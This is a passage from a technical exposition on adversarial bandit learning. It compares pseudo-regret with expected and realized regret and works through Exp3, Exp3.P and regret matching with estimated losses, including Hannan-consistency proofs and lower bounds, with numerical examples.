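$$\mathbb E\,R_n=\mathbb E\Big[\max_i\sum_{t=1}^n\big(\ell(I_t,J_t)-\ell(i,J_t)\big)\Big].$$

The pseudo-regret takes the average first and the maximum afterwards:

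$$\overline R_n=\max_i\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^n\big(\ell(I_t,J_t)-\ell(i,J_t)\big)\Big].$$

Expected regret compares the player with the action that turned out best in each run, while pseudo-regret uses the same action for comparison in every run. Pseudo-regret is therefore the weaker standard, and $\overline R_n\le\mathbb E\,R_n$. The two regrets are equal against an oblivious adversary, because each fixed action then has the same total loss in every run, and so the best action is also the same.

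Against an opponent who responds, they can be as far apart as possible. Suppose the player in matching pennies tosses a fair coin in every round. The opponent also tosses a coin in round 1, and from then on always names the side that the player drew in round 1. The player wants to match, so that side is free for the rest of the game and the other side always costs 1. Over 10,000 rounds the total losses are about:

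| | Player drew heads first | Player drew tails first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Always heads | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Always tails | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Better of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, always naming heads or always naming tails does no better than tossing a coin, so the pseudo-regret is exactly zero. But in every run, one side incurred no loss in almost every round, and the player named the other side about half the time. The expected regret is $(n-1)/2$. The realized regret is the number of later tosses that differ from the first, which lies between 4,800 and 5,200 with probability more than 0.9999. The player is about as far from Hannan consistency as a coin-tosser can be, and the pseudo-regret does not measure this failure.

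Expected regret can mislead as well, because a run with negative regret can cancel one with positive regret. Against the opponent who alternates between heads and tails, a player might also alternate, choosing the starting side by a single coin toss. For even $n$, the player loses either no rounds or all of them, while each fixed action loses $n/2$. The regret is $-n/2$ or $n/2$ with equal probability, so the expected regret is zero. The pseudo-regret is also zero, because the opponent is oblivious.

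### What pseudo-regret is good for

Small pseudo-regret does secure the value of the game in expectation. Let $p^*$ be a mixed strategy that guarantees $V$. The lowest expected total among the fixed actions cannot exceed the average of these totals weighted by $p^*$, and so

$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^n\ell(I_t,J_t)\;\le\;\min_i\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^n\ell(i,J_t)+\overline R_n\;\le\;nV+\overline R_n .$$

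Auer and colleagues use this argument to show that the player's expected average loss approaches the value of an unknown game. The coin-tosser in the table has an average loss of 1/2, which is the value of matching pennies. Baños's theorem is stronger in one respect, since it holds with probability 1 and not only on average.

*Efficient Online-Bandit Strategies for Minimax Learning Problems* (2021) notes that when two players use bandit strategies to compute an equilibrium, bounds on both players' pseudo-regret do not lead to a bound on the expected duality gap, the total that the two could gain by switching to best replies. The same example shows why. The opponent also has a pseudo-regret of zero, because any side they name is right half the time against a coin-tosser. But the opponent's average strategy is almost entirely heads or almost entirely tails, so the player could gain about 1/2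 per round by switching to that side, and the gap stays near 1/2 however long they play.

Even a player who, unlike one tossing a coin, has pseudo-regret of order $\sqrt n$ against every opponent can have expected regret of a larger order. Dani and Hayes showed this for Exp3, the simplest strategy of Auer and colleagues, which applies exponential weights to estimated losses. With a small probability $\gamma$, the player ignores the weights and picks an action at random to keep the estimates up to date. With suitable settings, Exp3 has pseudo-regret of order $\sqrt n$ even against opponents who respond to the player. Auer and colleagues had claimed the same bound for its expected regret, but Dani and Hayes constructed an opponent against whom that bound fails.

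There are two actions, and the opponent sets a threshold $\alpha$ of about $3\gamma$. In each round the opponent calculates the probability that the player will choose the first action. If it is below $\alpha$, the second action has a loss of 1. Otherwise, the first action does. This keeps the probability close to the threshold, in a repeating cycle:

1. While the probability is below $\alpha$, the player nearly always takes the second action and loses. It takes about $1/\alpha$ losses to push the probability back above the threshold.
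2. The first action now has a loss of 1, but the player takes it so rarely that they need about $1/\alpha$ rounds on average to find out. This wait varies a great deal. While it lasts, the first action accumulates losses and the player loses almost nothing.

The player's total loss is well above that of the first action if the waits in a run happen to be short, and well below it if they happen to be long. There are about $\alpha n/2$ waits, each with a typical variation of about $1/\alpha$, so their total length varies by something like $\sqrt{n/\alpha}$. With the usual choice of $\gamma$, of order $1/\sqrt n$, that variation is of order $n^{3/4}$.

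Averaged over all runs, the regret for the first action is only of order $\sqrt n$, because short and long waits balance out. The regret for the second action is also of order $\sqrt n$ and hardly varies. The external regret in each run is the larger of the two, so it is of order $n^{3/4}$ when the waits are short. Long waits don't cancel this, because the external regret can't fall below the regret for the second action. The expected regret is therefore also of order $n^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,000, while the pseudo-regret is 100.

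More exploration shortens the waits but itself adds about $\gamma n$ to the regret. The two sources of regret balance when $\gamma$ is of order $n^{-1/3}$, and Dani and Hayes sketch a proof that no choice of settings brings the expected regret of Exp3 below order $n^{2/3}$. Regret of that order still vanishes per round, but this depends on Exp3's exploration, and a bound on its pseudo-regret would not have been enough to prove it.

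### The bound that a game requires

For Hannan consistency in unknown games, the player needs a bound on realized regret that holds with high probability against every non-oblivious adversary. More precisely, a single strategy should satisfy

$$\Pr(R_n>b_n)\le\delta_n\qquad\text{for every }n,$$

where $b_n/n$ goes to zero and the sum of the $\delta_n$ is finite. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then gives $R_n\le b_n$ from some round onwards, with probability 1.

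It is enough to prove such a bound for one fixed action at a time. If the regret for each action exceeds $b_n$ with probability at most $\delta_n/N$, the probability that any of the $N$ regrets exceeds $b_n$ is at most $\delta_n$. The external regret is the largest of these, so the same bound holds for it, even though the opponent's reactions may determine which action turns out best. *Small-loss bounds for online learning with partial information* (2017) uses this step to pass from fixed actions to the best action in hindsight.

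Bounds on expectations do not combine in this way. In the matching pennies table, the regret for heads is about $5{,}000$ in half of the runs and $-5{,}000$ in the others, and the same is true of tails. Each regret averages zero, but one of the two is large in every run. A high-probability bound for heads alone would fail in half of the runs.

Combining the bounds usually weakens the guarantee only slightly, because $b_n$ tends to depend on $N$ and $\delta_n$ only through $\ln(N/\delta_n)$. The effect can be larger when there are very many actions. In a linear bandit problem, each action is a vector with $d$ coordinates and its loss is a weighted sum of them. The main term of the bound in *Bias no more* (2020) is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$ when the adversary responds, because the proof has to cover all the comparison actions at once. At the time, it was not known whether any strategy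 could avoid the extra factor.

Auer and colleagues prove a high-probability bound for a modified strategy, Exp3.P, and their result on Hannan consistency depends on it. But such bounds are harder to obtain, and *Explore no more* (2015) notes that most of the literature on adversarial bandits bounds the pseudo-regret instead. Pseudo-regret bounds apply directly, at least in expectation, to an opponent who ignores the player. If the opponents respond to the player, these bounds guarantee the player the value of the game on average but do not establish Hannan consistency.

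## Foster-Vohra and Hart-Mas-Colell strategies from own payoffs alone

To use Hannan's strategy or regret matching in an unknown game, a player has to estimate the losses of the actions they did not take. The estimates are crude, but their errors average out over many rounds if the player keeps trying every action now and then.

### Estimating losses the player never sees

A pollster who interviews one household in ten in a city and one in two in a village can count each city answer ten times and each village answer twice. Both places then have the right weight on average. A bandit player can weight their own observations in the same way. If $p_{i,t}$ is the probability of taking action $i$ in round $t$, the importance-weighted estimate of its loss is

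$$\tilde\ell_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\ell(i,J_t)/p_{i,t} & \text{if } I_t=i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The player knows everything in this formula, because the only loss in it is the one they have just suffered. The estimate is also unbiased. Given the past and the opponents' move $J_t$, the player takes action $i$ with probability $p_{i,t}$, so as long as this probability is positive,

$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde\ell_{i,t}\,\big|\,\text{past},J_t\big]=p_{i,t}\cdot\frac{\ell(i,J_t)}{p_{i,t}}+(1-p_{i,t})\cdot 0=\ell(i,J_t).$$

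The opponents may choose $J_t$ in any way, even by reacting to all of the player's earlier actions, so long as they choose without seeing the current draw.

Suppose the player chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their losses this round are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. If the player draws the third action, its estimated loss is $0.5/0.1=5$, although no real loss can exceed 1.

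| Action drawn | Probability | Estimate for first | Estimate for second | Estimate for third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Average** | | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Every estimate in the table is wrong, but the averages are exactly right.

### Why the player must keep exploring

Rare actions have the noisiest estimates. The variance of $\tilde\ell_{i,t}$ is $\ell(i,J_t)^2\,(1/p_{i,t}-1)$, which gives the third action a standard deviation of 1.5. If its loss is 0.5 in every round, its true total over 10,000 rounds is 5,000, and the estimated total is typically off by about 150. If the player takes the action with probability 0.001 instead, the typical error is about 1,580. There is also a 37 per cent chance that the player never takes the action in the first 1,000 rounds, which leaves its estimated total at 0 when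 the true total is 500.

The usual remedy is forced exploration. The player works out a mixed strategy $q_t$ from the estimates and then mixes it with uniform play:

$$p_{i,t}=(1-\gamma)\,q_{i,t}+\frac{\gamma}{N}.$$

Every action now has a probability of at least $\gamma/N$, so no estimate can exceed $N/\gamma$. This change raises the player's expected loss by at most $\gamma$ per round. The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 come from $q=(5/7,\,2/7,\,0)$ and $\gamma=0.3$. Since $q$ gives the third action probability zero, the player tries it only to keep its estimate up to date.

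A player who estimates payoffs and does not explore can get stuck on a worse action forever. In a footnote to their paper on the general class of strategies, Hart and Mas-Colell propose replacing the unknown regrets with estimates, which they write in terms of payoffs. The formula has no exploration term, though they refer to an earlier paper for details. Suppose the first of two actions always pays 0.5 and the second always pays 1. In round 1 the player chooses by a fair coin toss and gets the first action. Its estimated payoff is 1, which is 0.5 more than the player received, while the estimate for the second action is 0. Regret matching then chooses the first action with certainty. In every later round, the estimate for the first action equals what the player receives, so its total estimated regret stays at 0.5, while that of the second falls by 0.5. The player never tries the better action,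 and their true average regret is 0.5.

The same mistake is less harmful with losses. An action the player never takes has an estimated loss of zero, which makes it look better than it is. Its estimated regret rises whenever the player loses anything, and eventually the player tries it. But without exploration, a single estimate can be arbitrarily large, and the proofs below need a bound on it.

### Foster and Vohra's limited-feedback strategy

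Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, whose rule for choosing between two forecasters is a case of Hannan's strategy, also found a Hannan-consistent strategy for bandit feedback. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi trace it to Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), while Hart and Mas-Colell cite both that paper and the 1993 paper on forecasters. Neither pair credits it to Foster and Vohra's 1999 survey, *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem*. The 1998 paper is mainly about a different problem, making a forecaster's stated probabilities agree with the frequencies of the events.

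The simplest strategy of this kind separates exploration from ordinary play. The version below is a reconstruction, and Foster and Vohra's may differ. The player takes any full-information rule, such as exponential weights, and in each round tosses a coin that lands heads with a small probability $\varepsilon$.

1. On heads, the player explores. They choose one of the $N$ actions with equal probability and observe its loss. They then update the full-information rule with a list of losses that contains $N$ times the observed loss for that action and zero for all the others.
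2. On tails, the player draws an action from the rule's current mixed strategy and ignores the loss it brings.

Each action has probability $1/N$ in an exploration round, so multiplying by $N$ is importance weighting and makes the list an unbiased estimate of all $N$ losses.

Exploration costs at most $\varepsilon n$ on average. To find the cost of estimation error, note that the player updates the rule about $\varepsilon n$ times, with numbers between 0 and $N$. The bound for exponential weights over that many rounds, multiplied by $N$ for the larger scale, is $N\sqrt{(\varepsilon n\ln N)/2}$. The exploration rounds are a random sample containing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all rounds, so the regret over the whole game is larger by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. Against each fixed action, the player's expected regret is at most

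$$\varepsilon n+N\sqrt{\frac{n\ln N}{2\varepsilon}}.$$

The first term grows with $\varepsilon$ and the second shrinks. The best compromise has $\varepsilon$ of order $n^{-1/3}$, and the bound is then

$$\tfrac32\,(N^2\ln N)^{1/3}\,n^{2/3}.$$

In matching pennies over 10,000 rounds, the player should explore about 3.3 per cent of the time. The bound on regret is then about 978, compared with 59 under full information.

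This bound is on pseudo-regret, but realized regret has the same order up to logarithmic factors, because the estimated total for each action is typically off by at most about $\sqrt{nN/\varepsilon}$, which is also of order $n^{2/3}$. Other full-information rules work too. Blum and Mansour describe a general conversion from full information to bandit feedback, and *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits* proves a bound of order $n^{2/3}$ for Hannan's strategy when the player learns only from exploration rounds, even against adaptive opponents.

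The coin toss is essential because an opponent could exploit a known schedule. Suppose the player in matching pennies explored in every thirtieth round and the opponent knew this. The opponent could name tails in those rounds and heads in the rest. The player would learn to name tails and would lose almost every round, while always naming heads would have lost only one in thirty. When a fresh coin toss decides each round, the opponent has to move without knowing whether the player will explore, so the exploration rounds are a fair sample even if the opponent reacts to everything that came before.

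In some games, the player does have to accept extra losses to get information in this way. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider a player who knows the loss matrix but can be sure of learning the opponents' move only by taking one particular action, which may incur a large loss. Exploring with that action alone gives a regret of at most $8n^{2/3}(\ln(4N/\delta))^{1/3}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound depends on $N$ only through a logarithm, because one exploratory round reveals the whole column of losses. They also prove more generally that, for known matrices with a fixed table of feedback, some strategy achieves average regret of order $n^{-1/3}$ whenever Hannan consistency is possible. For some of these games, no strategy achieves total regret of lower order than $n^{2/3}$. Hannan consistency may be impossible, for instance if different actions are best against two of the opponents'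 moves but those moves always produce the same feedback.

A player in an unknown game has more information than that, since every round reveals a loss. The strategy with the coin discards most of these observations.

### Regret matching on estimated regrets

Hart and Mas-Colell's strategy uses the observation from every round. The player replaces each change in regret with the estimate

$$\tilde r_{i,t}=\ell(I_t,J_t)-\tilde\ell_{i,t},$$

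adds these up to get the estimated regrets $\tilde R_{i,t}$, and then mixes regret matching with uniform play:

$$p_{i,t}=(1-\gamma_t)\frac{(\tilde R_{i,t-1})_+}{\sum_k(\tilde R_{k,t-1})_+}+\frac{\gamma_t}{N}.$$

If no estimated regret is positive, the player can choose an action uniformly at random. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi attribute the proof that this strategy is Hannan consistent to Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, which is about unknown games. A later section covers that paper's main procedure, modified regret matching, which compares pairs of actions.

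When an action chosen with probability $p$ incurs a loss of $x$, its estimated regret falls by $x(1/p-1)$ and the estimated regret for every other action rises by $x$. If there is no loss, the estimates don't change.

Here are four rounds of rock-paper-scissors with $\gamma=0.3$. The player's loss is 0 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a defeat. The player sees only three unlabelled buttons and does not know the opponent's moves or the true regrets in the last column. Each triple lists the values for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

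| Round | Probabilities | Player | Opponent | Loss | Estimated regrets | True regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | rock | paper | 1 | −2, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | scissors | rock | 1 | −1, 2, −0.22 | 0.5, 1.5, 1 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | rock | rock | 0.5 | −5.5, 2.5, 0.28 | 0.5, 2, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.10, 0.73, 0.17 | paper | rock | 0 | −5.5, 2.5, 0.28 | 0, 2, −0.5 |

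In round 3 the player tries rock, which had a probability of only 0.1, and draws. The estimated loss is 5, so the estimated regret for rock drops to −5.5, although the true regret is 0.5. The player must lose a total of 5.5 on the other buttons before this estimate is positive again, and more if they play rock and lose, which lowers the estimate further. Until then they play rock only when exploring. In round 4 the player wins, and the true regrets for rock and scissors fall, but the estimates do not change. Despite these errors, the player already favours paper, which has the highest true regret.

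### Why Blackwell's condition holds only approximately

With full information, regret matching works because the expected change in regrets is perpendicular to the current positive regrets. Exploration tilts this angle slightly. Let $a_i=(\tilde R_{i,t-1})_+$, let $A$ be their sum, and suppose that $A$ is positive. Write $q$ for the regret-matching strategy $q_i=a_i/A$ and $u$ for uniform play. The estimates are unbiased, so if the opponents make the move $j$,

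$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i a_i\,\tilde r_{i,t}\,\Big|\,\text{past}\Big]=A\big(\ell(p_t,j)-\ell(q,j)\big)=\gamma_t A\big(\ell(u,j)-\ell(q,j)\big)\;\le\;\gamma_tA .$$

Blackwell's condition requires this to be at most zero. In round 4 of the example, the player's expected loss against rock is 0.22, but would be 0.10 without exploration. The opponent can therefore push the estimated regrets outwards a little, in proportion to the difference of 0.12.

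If $\gamma$ stays fixed, the average regret may not go to zero. Suppose one of two actions always loses 1 and the other always loses 0. In the long run the player takes the bad action in at least a fraction $\gamma/2$ of the rounds, so the average regret cannot fall below $\gamma/2$. $\gamma_t$ must therefore go to zero, but slowly enough to keep the estimates under control. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that $\gamma_t=t^a$ works for any $a$ between $-1/2$ and 0. With $a=-1/4$, the probability of exploring falls to 10 per cent by round 10,000, and the player has explored about 1,330 times by then.

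### The proof of Hannan consistency

The proof follows the squared length of the positive part of the estimated regrets, $\tilde\Phi_t=\sum_i(\tilde R_{i,t})_+^2$. As with full information,

$$\tilde\Phi_t\;\le\;\tilde\Phi_{t-1}+2\sum_i(\tilde R_{i,t-1})_+\,\tilde r_{i,t}+\sum_i\tilde r_{i,t}^{\,2}.$$

The aim is to show that $\tilde\Phi_n/n^2$ goes to zero. The largest estimated regret is at most $\sqrt{\tilde\Phi_n}$, so this limit implies that the estimated regrets per round have a limit superior of at most zero.

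Split the middle sum into its expected value given the past and a deviation that averages zero. This leaves three quantities to control.

- **The push from exploration.** No estimated regret rises by more than 1 in a round, so before round $t$ the positive ones add up to at most $Nt$. The expected value of the middle term is therefore at most $2\gamma_tNt$.
- **The squares.** No $\tilde r_{i,t}$ is larger in size than $N/\gamma_t$, so the last sum is at most $N^3/\gamma_t^2$.
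- **Luck in the draws.** The deviations in round $t$ are of order $t/\gamma_t$ at most. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality limits how far they can add up, with a probability of failure of at most $1/n^2$.

It remains to pass from estimated regrets to real ones. For each action $i$,

$$R_{i,n}=\tilde R_{i,n}+\sum_{t=1}^n\big(\tilde\ell_{i,t}-\ell(i,J_t)\big).$$

The terms of the last sum have mean zero given the past and are at most $N/\gamma_t$ in size, so the same inequality applies. With $\gamma_t=t^a$, the four quantities grow as follows, up to factors that depend only on $N$ and $a$. The proof divides the first three by $n^2$, because they are parts of a squared length, and the last by $n$.

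| Quantity | Growth | After division | Goes to zero if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push from exploration | $n^{2+a}$ | $n^{a}$ | $a<0$ |
| Squares | $n^{1-2a}$ | $n^{-1-2a}$ | $a>-1/2$ |
| Luck in the draws | $n^{3/2-a}\sqrt{\ln n}$ | $n^{-1/2-a}\sqrt{\ln n}$ | $a>-1/2$ |
| Errors in the estimates | $n^{1/2-a}\sqrt{\ln n}$ | $n^{-1/2-a}\sqrt{\ln n}$ | $a>-1/2$ |

The probabilities of failure have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the bounds hold from some round onwards. Every $R_{i,n}/n$ then has limit superior at most zero, so the strategy is Hannan consistent.

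The opponents may respond to the player, because each step averages only over the player's current draw, with the past and the opponents' current move held fixed. Opponents who react can influence later estimates, but cannot bias them or make them larger than $N/\gamma_t$. The argument also deals with realized regret directly, so it avoids the gap between pseudo-regret and expected regret that appeared with Exp3.

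### How much the proof gives away

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that the rates this proof yields are far from optimal. The best rate in the table is at $a=-1/4$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average regret there shrinks like $n^{-1/8}$, so making it ten times smaller would take a hundred million times as many rounds.

Much of this comes from using the largest possible value of each estimate. An estimate as large as $N/\gamma$ requires the player to draw an action whose probability is only $\gamma/N$. The expected value of $\sum_i\tilde r_{i,t}^{\,2}$ is therefore at most $N^2/\gamma$, instead of $N^3/\gamma^2$. The assumption that the positive regrets might add up to $Nt$ is also wasteful, because their sum is at most $\sqrt{N\tilde\Phi_{t-1}}$. With these two changes and a fixed $\gamma$, the same recursion gives

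$$\mathbb E\max_i\tilde R_{i,n}\;\le\;\gamma n\sqrt N+N\sqrt{\frac n\gamma}.$$

The errors in the estimates add at most another $N\sqrt{n/\gamma}$ to the expected regret. The total is smallest at $\gamma=(N/n)^{1/3}$, where

$$\mathbb E\,R_n\;\le\;3N^{5/6}n^{2/3}.$$

This bound has the same order as the one for the strategy with separate exploration rounds, and it holds for expected regret against opponents who respond. For two actions, it is about 25 per cent of the number of rounds in a game of 10,000 rounds and about 5 per cent in a game of a million. If $\gamma_t=t^a$, the same calculation shows that the expected regret per round vanishes for every $a$ between $-1$ and 0. The stricter limit of $-1/2$ comes from the crude bounds in the almost-sure proof, so the strategy doesn't necessarily fail when $a$ is lower.

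The proof depends little on the choice of regret matching. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi state the theorem for a general potential, and the range from $-1/2$ to 0 works for every strategy that chooses actions in proportion to $(\tilde R_{i,t-1})_+^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha\ge1$. It also covers exponential weights with estimated losses, for which a finer analysis reduces the regret to order $\sqrt n$.

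## The best possible rates with bandit feedback

A player under bandit feedback observes one loss per round, while a player with full information observes all $N$. As a result, the strategies of the last section had regret of order $n^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt n$. Auer and colleagues showed that this slower rate is avoidable with their strategy Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", which has pseudo-regret of order $\sqrt n$. The missing information still increases the regret by a factor of about $\sqrt N$.

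### Exp3 and the term that decides its rate

Exp3 applies exponential weights to importance-weighted loss estimates. The player keeps a running total $\tilde L_{i,t}$ of these estimates for each action $i$. In round $t$ the player does three things.

1. Compute a mixed strategy $q_t$, with $q_{i,t}$ proportional to $e^{-\eta\tilde L_{i,t-1}}$.
2. Draw an action from $p_{i,t}=(1-\gamma)q_{i,t}+\gamma/N$.
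3. Divide the loss by the probability of the action drawn, and add the result to that action's total.

Under full information, every loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the growth of the potential by $\eta/8$ per round. An estimated loss can be as large as $N/\gamma$, which weakens the bound to $\eta N^2/(8\gamma^2)$ and gives only a regret bound of order $n^{3/4}$.

The inequality $e^{-x}\le 1-x+x^2/2$, which holds for all $x\ge0$, does better. It gives, for every action $k$,

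$$\sum_{t=1}^n\sum_i q_{i,t}\tilde\ell_{i,t}-\tilde L_{k,n}\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_{t=1}^n\sum_i q_{i,t}\,\tilde\ell_{i,t}^{\,2}.$$

The estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side has the same expected value as the regret of $q_t$ against action $k$. The rate therefore depends on how tightly we can bound the squares on the right.

Only the action just drawn has a nonzero estimate, so the sum over $i$ has a single term. Leaving aside a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels later, this term is at most $1/p_{I_t,t}$, and exploration keeps that below $N/\gamma$. If we use this largest value in every round and add $\gamma n$ for the cost of exploring, the pseudo-regret is at most

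$$\gamma n+\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta nN}{2\gamma}.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ and $\gamma$ makes this of order $n^{2/3}$.

But $1/p_{I_t,t}$ is large only when the player draws an action that they rarely draw. With $\gamma=0$, so that $q_t=p_t$, the expected value of the sum given the past is

$$\sum_i p_{i,t}\cdot\frac{\ell(i,J_t)^2}{p_{i,t}}=\sum_i\ell(i,J_t)^2\;\le\;N .$$

The probabilities cancel. Take the last section's example of three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and losses 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The sum is 0.15, 1.2 or 2.5, depending on the draw, but its average is only 0.7. The proof no longer needs an upper limit on single estimates, so the player can drop forced exploration altogether. The pseudo-regret is then at most $(\ln N)/\eta+\eta nN/2$, and $\eta=\sqrt{2(\ln N)/(nN)}$ gives

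$$\overline R_n\;\le\;\sqrt{2nN\ln N}.$$

| How the proof controls the estimates | Order in $n$ | Bound for $N=4$, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| By their range (Hoeffding) | $n^{3/4}$ | 3,650 |
| By the largest possible square | $n^{2/3}$ | 1,956 |
| By the expected square | $n^{1/2}$ | 333 |

The strategy is almost the same in all three rows, and most of the improvement comes from the proof.

Auer and colleagues stated Exp3 for payoffs, and their version does need exploration, for two reasons. Without it, the algorithm risks getting stuck on a worse action, as the last section described. Payoffs also make the exponent in the weights positive, and the corresponding inequality holds only while the exponent stays below a fixed limit. The bound for payoffs is $2.63\sqrt{nN\ln N}$, or about 619 for the numbers in the table.

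### Exp3.P: a bonus for every action

These are bounds on pseudo-regret, so they do not establish Hannan consistency against opponents who respond to the player. Auer and colleagues point out that the obstacle is the variance of the estimates. With the usual amount of exploration, the variance of a single estimate can reach order $\sqrt n$. The variance of the sum of estimates over $n$ rounds can then reach order $n^{3/2}$, giving a typical error of order $n^{3/4}$. This hurts the player when the estimates make a good action look worse than it is.

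Their remedy, Exp3.P, makes every action look slightly better than the evidence suggests. The version here is Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's. It uses payoffs, $g(i,j)=1-\ell(i,j)$, and adds a bonus to every action's estimate in every round, including the actions that the player did not take:

$$g'_{i,t}=\tilde g_{i,t}+\frac{\beta}{p_{i,t}},\qquad \tilde g_{i,t}=\begin{cases}g(i,J_t)/p_{i,t}&\text{if }I_t=i,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

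The player then applies exponential weights to the totals of $g'_{i,t}$ and mixes in uniform play with probability $\gamma$.

The bonus has exactly the right form to cancel the effect of the variance. Given the past and the opponents' move, the error $g(i,J_t)-\tilde g_{i,t}$ has mean zero, variance at most $1/p_{i,t}$, and is never above 1. (This upper limit is the reason for using payoffs. The corresponding error for losses can be as large as $1/p_{i,t}$.) Since $e^x\le1+x+x^2$ for $x\le1$,

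$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta(g(i,J_t)-\tilde g_{i,t})}\,\big|\,\text{past},J_t\big]\;\le\;1+\frac{\beta^2}{p_{i,t}}\;\le\;e^{\beta^2/p_{i,t}} .$$

Subtracting the bonus inside the exponent multiplies the left-hand side by $e^{-\beta^2/p_{i,t}}$, making it at most 1. The product over all rounds then also has expected value at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an action's true total payoff exceeds its estimated total by more than $\beta nN$ is at most $e^{-\beta^2nN}$. With $\beta=\sqrt{\ln(N/\delta)/(nN)}$ this is $\delta/N$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ no action's true total payoff exceeds its estimated total by more than $\beta nN$.

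This holds for whichever action turns out best in the run, even against an opponent who responds to the player. An action with probability $p_{i,t}$ gets a bonus of $\beta/p_{i,t}$, so the bonuses add only $N\beta$ per round on average, however small some of the probabilities are.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set $\gamma=4N\beta/(3+\beta)$ and $\eta=\gamma/(2N)$. For $n\ge8N\ln(N/\delta)$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

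$$R_n\;\le\;\frac{11}{2}\sqrt{nN\ln\frac N\delta}+\frac{\ln N}{2}.$$

With four actions, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, $\beta$ is about 0.012 and the player chooses uniformly in 6.5 per cent of the rounds. An action with probability 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.02 per round, and one at the minimum probability of 0.016 gets 0.75.

These settings depend on $n$ and $\delta$, whereas Hannan consistency requires one strategy that works forever. Auer and colleagues therefore restart Exp3.P in blocks, each twice as long as the one before. If the player uses $\delta=1/r^2$ in block $r$, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 the regret bound holds in all but finitely many blocks.

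The bound for a block also covers every round inside it. An opponent could wait until the regret exceeds the bound and then give all actions equal losses until the block ends, which would keep the regret unchanged. The theorem applies to this opponent too, so the probability that the regret exceeds the bound at least once during the block is at most $\delta$. Regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets in the blocks, and the latest blocks dominate this sum because the block lengths double. For a fixed number of actions, the regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{n\ln\ln n}$ with probability 1, and the player is Hannan consistent in any unknown game with losses in a known range.

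### Too few samples to find the best action

No strategy can improve much on $\sqrt{nN}$. Suppose every action loses with probability $1/2$, except for one, chosen at random, which loses with probability $1/2-\varepsilon$. The player has $n$ observations to divide among $N$ actions, or about $n/N$ each, so the observed frequency of losses for one action is typically off by about $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/n}$. If $\varepsilon$ is no larger than this, the player cannot reliably tell which action is best, and in most rounds its expected loss is $\varepsilon$ higher than the best action's. With $\varepsilon$ about as large as this error, the total excess loss is of order $n\sqrt{N/n}=\sqrt{nN}$.

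With four actions, 10,000 rounds and $\varepsilon=0.0075$, the observed frequency after 2,500 tries has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which is larger than the 0.75-point difference the player is trying to detect.

To turn this into a proof, Auer and colleagues compare play in this game with play in a game where all the coins are fair. In the latter, the player takes an average action $n/N$ times. Making one action better by $\varepsilon$ changes what the player sees only slightly, and an inequality from information theory shows that it raises the expected number of times the player takes that action by at most about $n\varepsilon\sqrt{n/N}$, averaged over the possible choices of the better action. Hence

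$$\mathbb E\,R_n\;\ge\;\varepsilon n\Big(1-\frac1N-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac nN}\Big),$$

up to a negligible correction when $\varepsilon$ is small. In the example the right-hand side is about 28. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's general bound is $0.137\sqrt{nN}$, or about 27. The opponent in this construction ignores the player completely, so the limit applies even to the easiest kind of adversary.

The gap $\varepsilon$ must shrink as $n$ grows. If a casino's machines have fixed distributions that do not depend on $n$, the player eventually identifies the best one, and Lai and Robbins showed that the regret need only grow like $\ln n$. Auer and colleagues stress that this difference comes from whether the distributions are chosen before or after $n$. A bound that holds for every $n$ must allow for distributions chosen after $n$ is known.

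Bandit feedback also removes some advantages that a player with full information has in easy games. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, 2016) considers losses that rise and fall together across all actions from round to round, with one action always slightly better than the rest. Under full information, some strategies have bounded regret when one action is best in every round, because the player can compare the actions directly. A bandit player sees only the loss of the chosen action and cannot tell a bad action from a bad round, so their regret can still be of order $\sqrt{nN}$. Bandit players do benefit when the best action has a low total loss $L^*$. Known strategies achieve expected regret of order $\sqrt{L^*N\ln N}$ against an oblivious adversary, apart from a smaller term, and Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove that this bound can be improved only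 in its logarithmic factors.

### What the numbers mean

For four actions, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, the formulas give:

| | Kind of statement | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, full information | At most this, with probability 0.99 | 235 |
| Exp3.P, bandit feedback | At most this, with probability 0.99 | 2,690 |
| Lower bound, bandit feedback | At least this on average, against some opponent | 27 |

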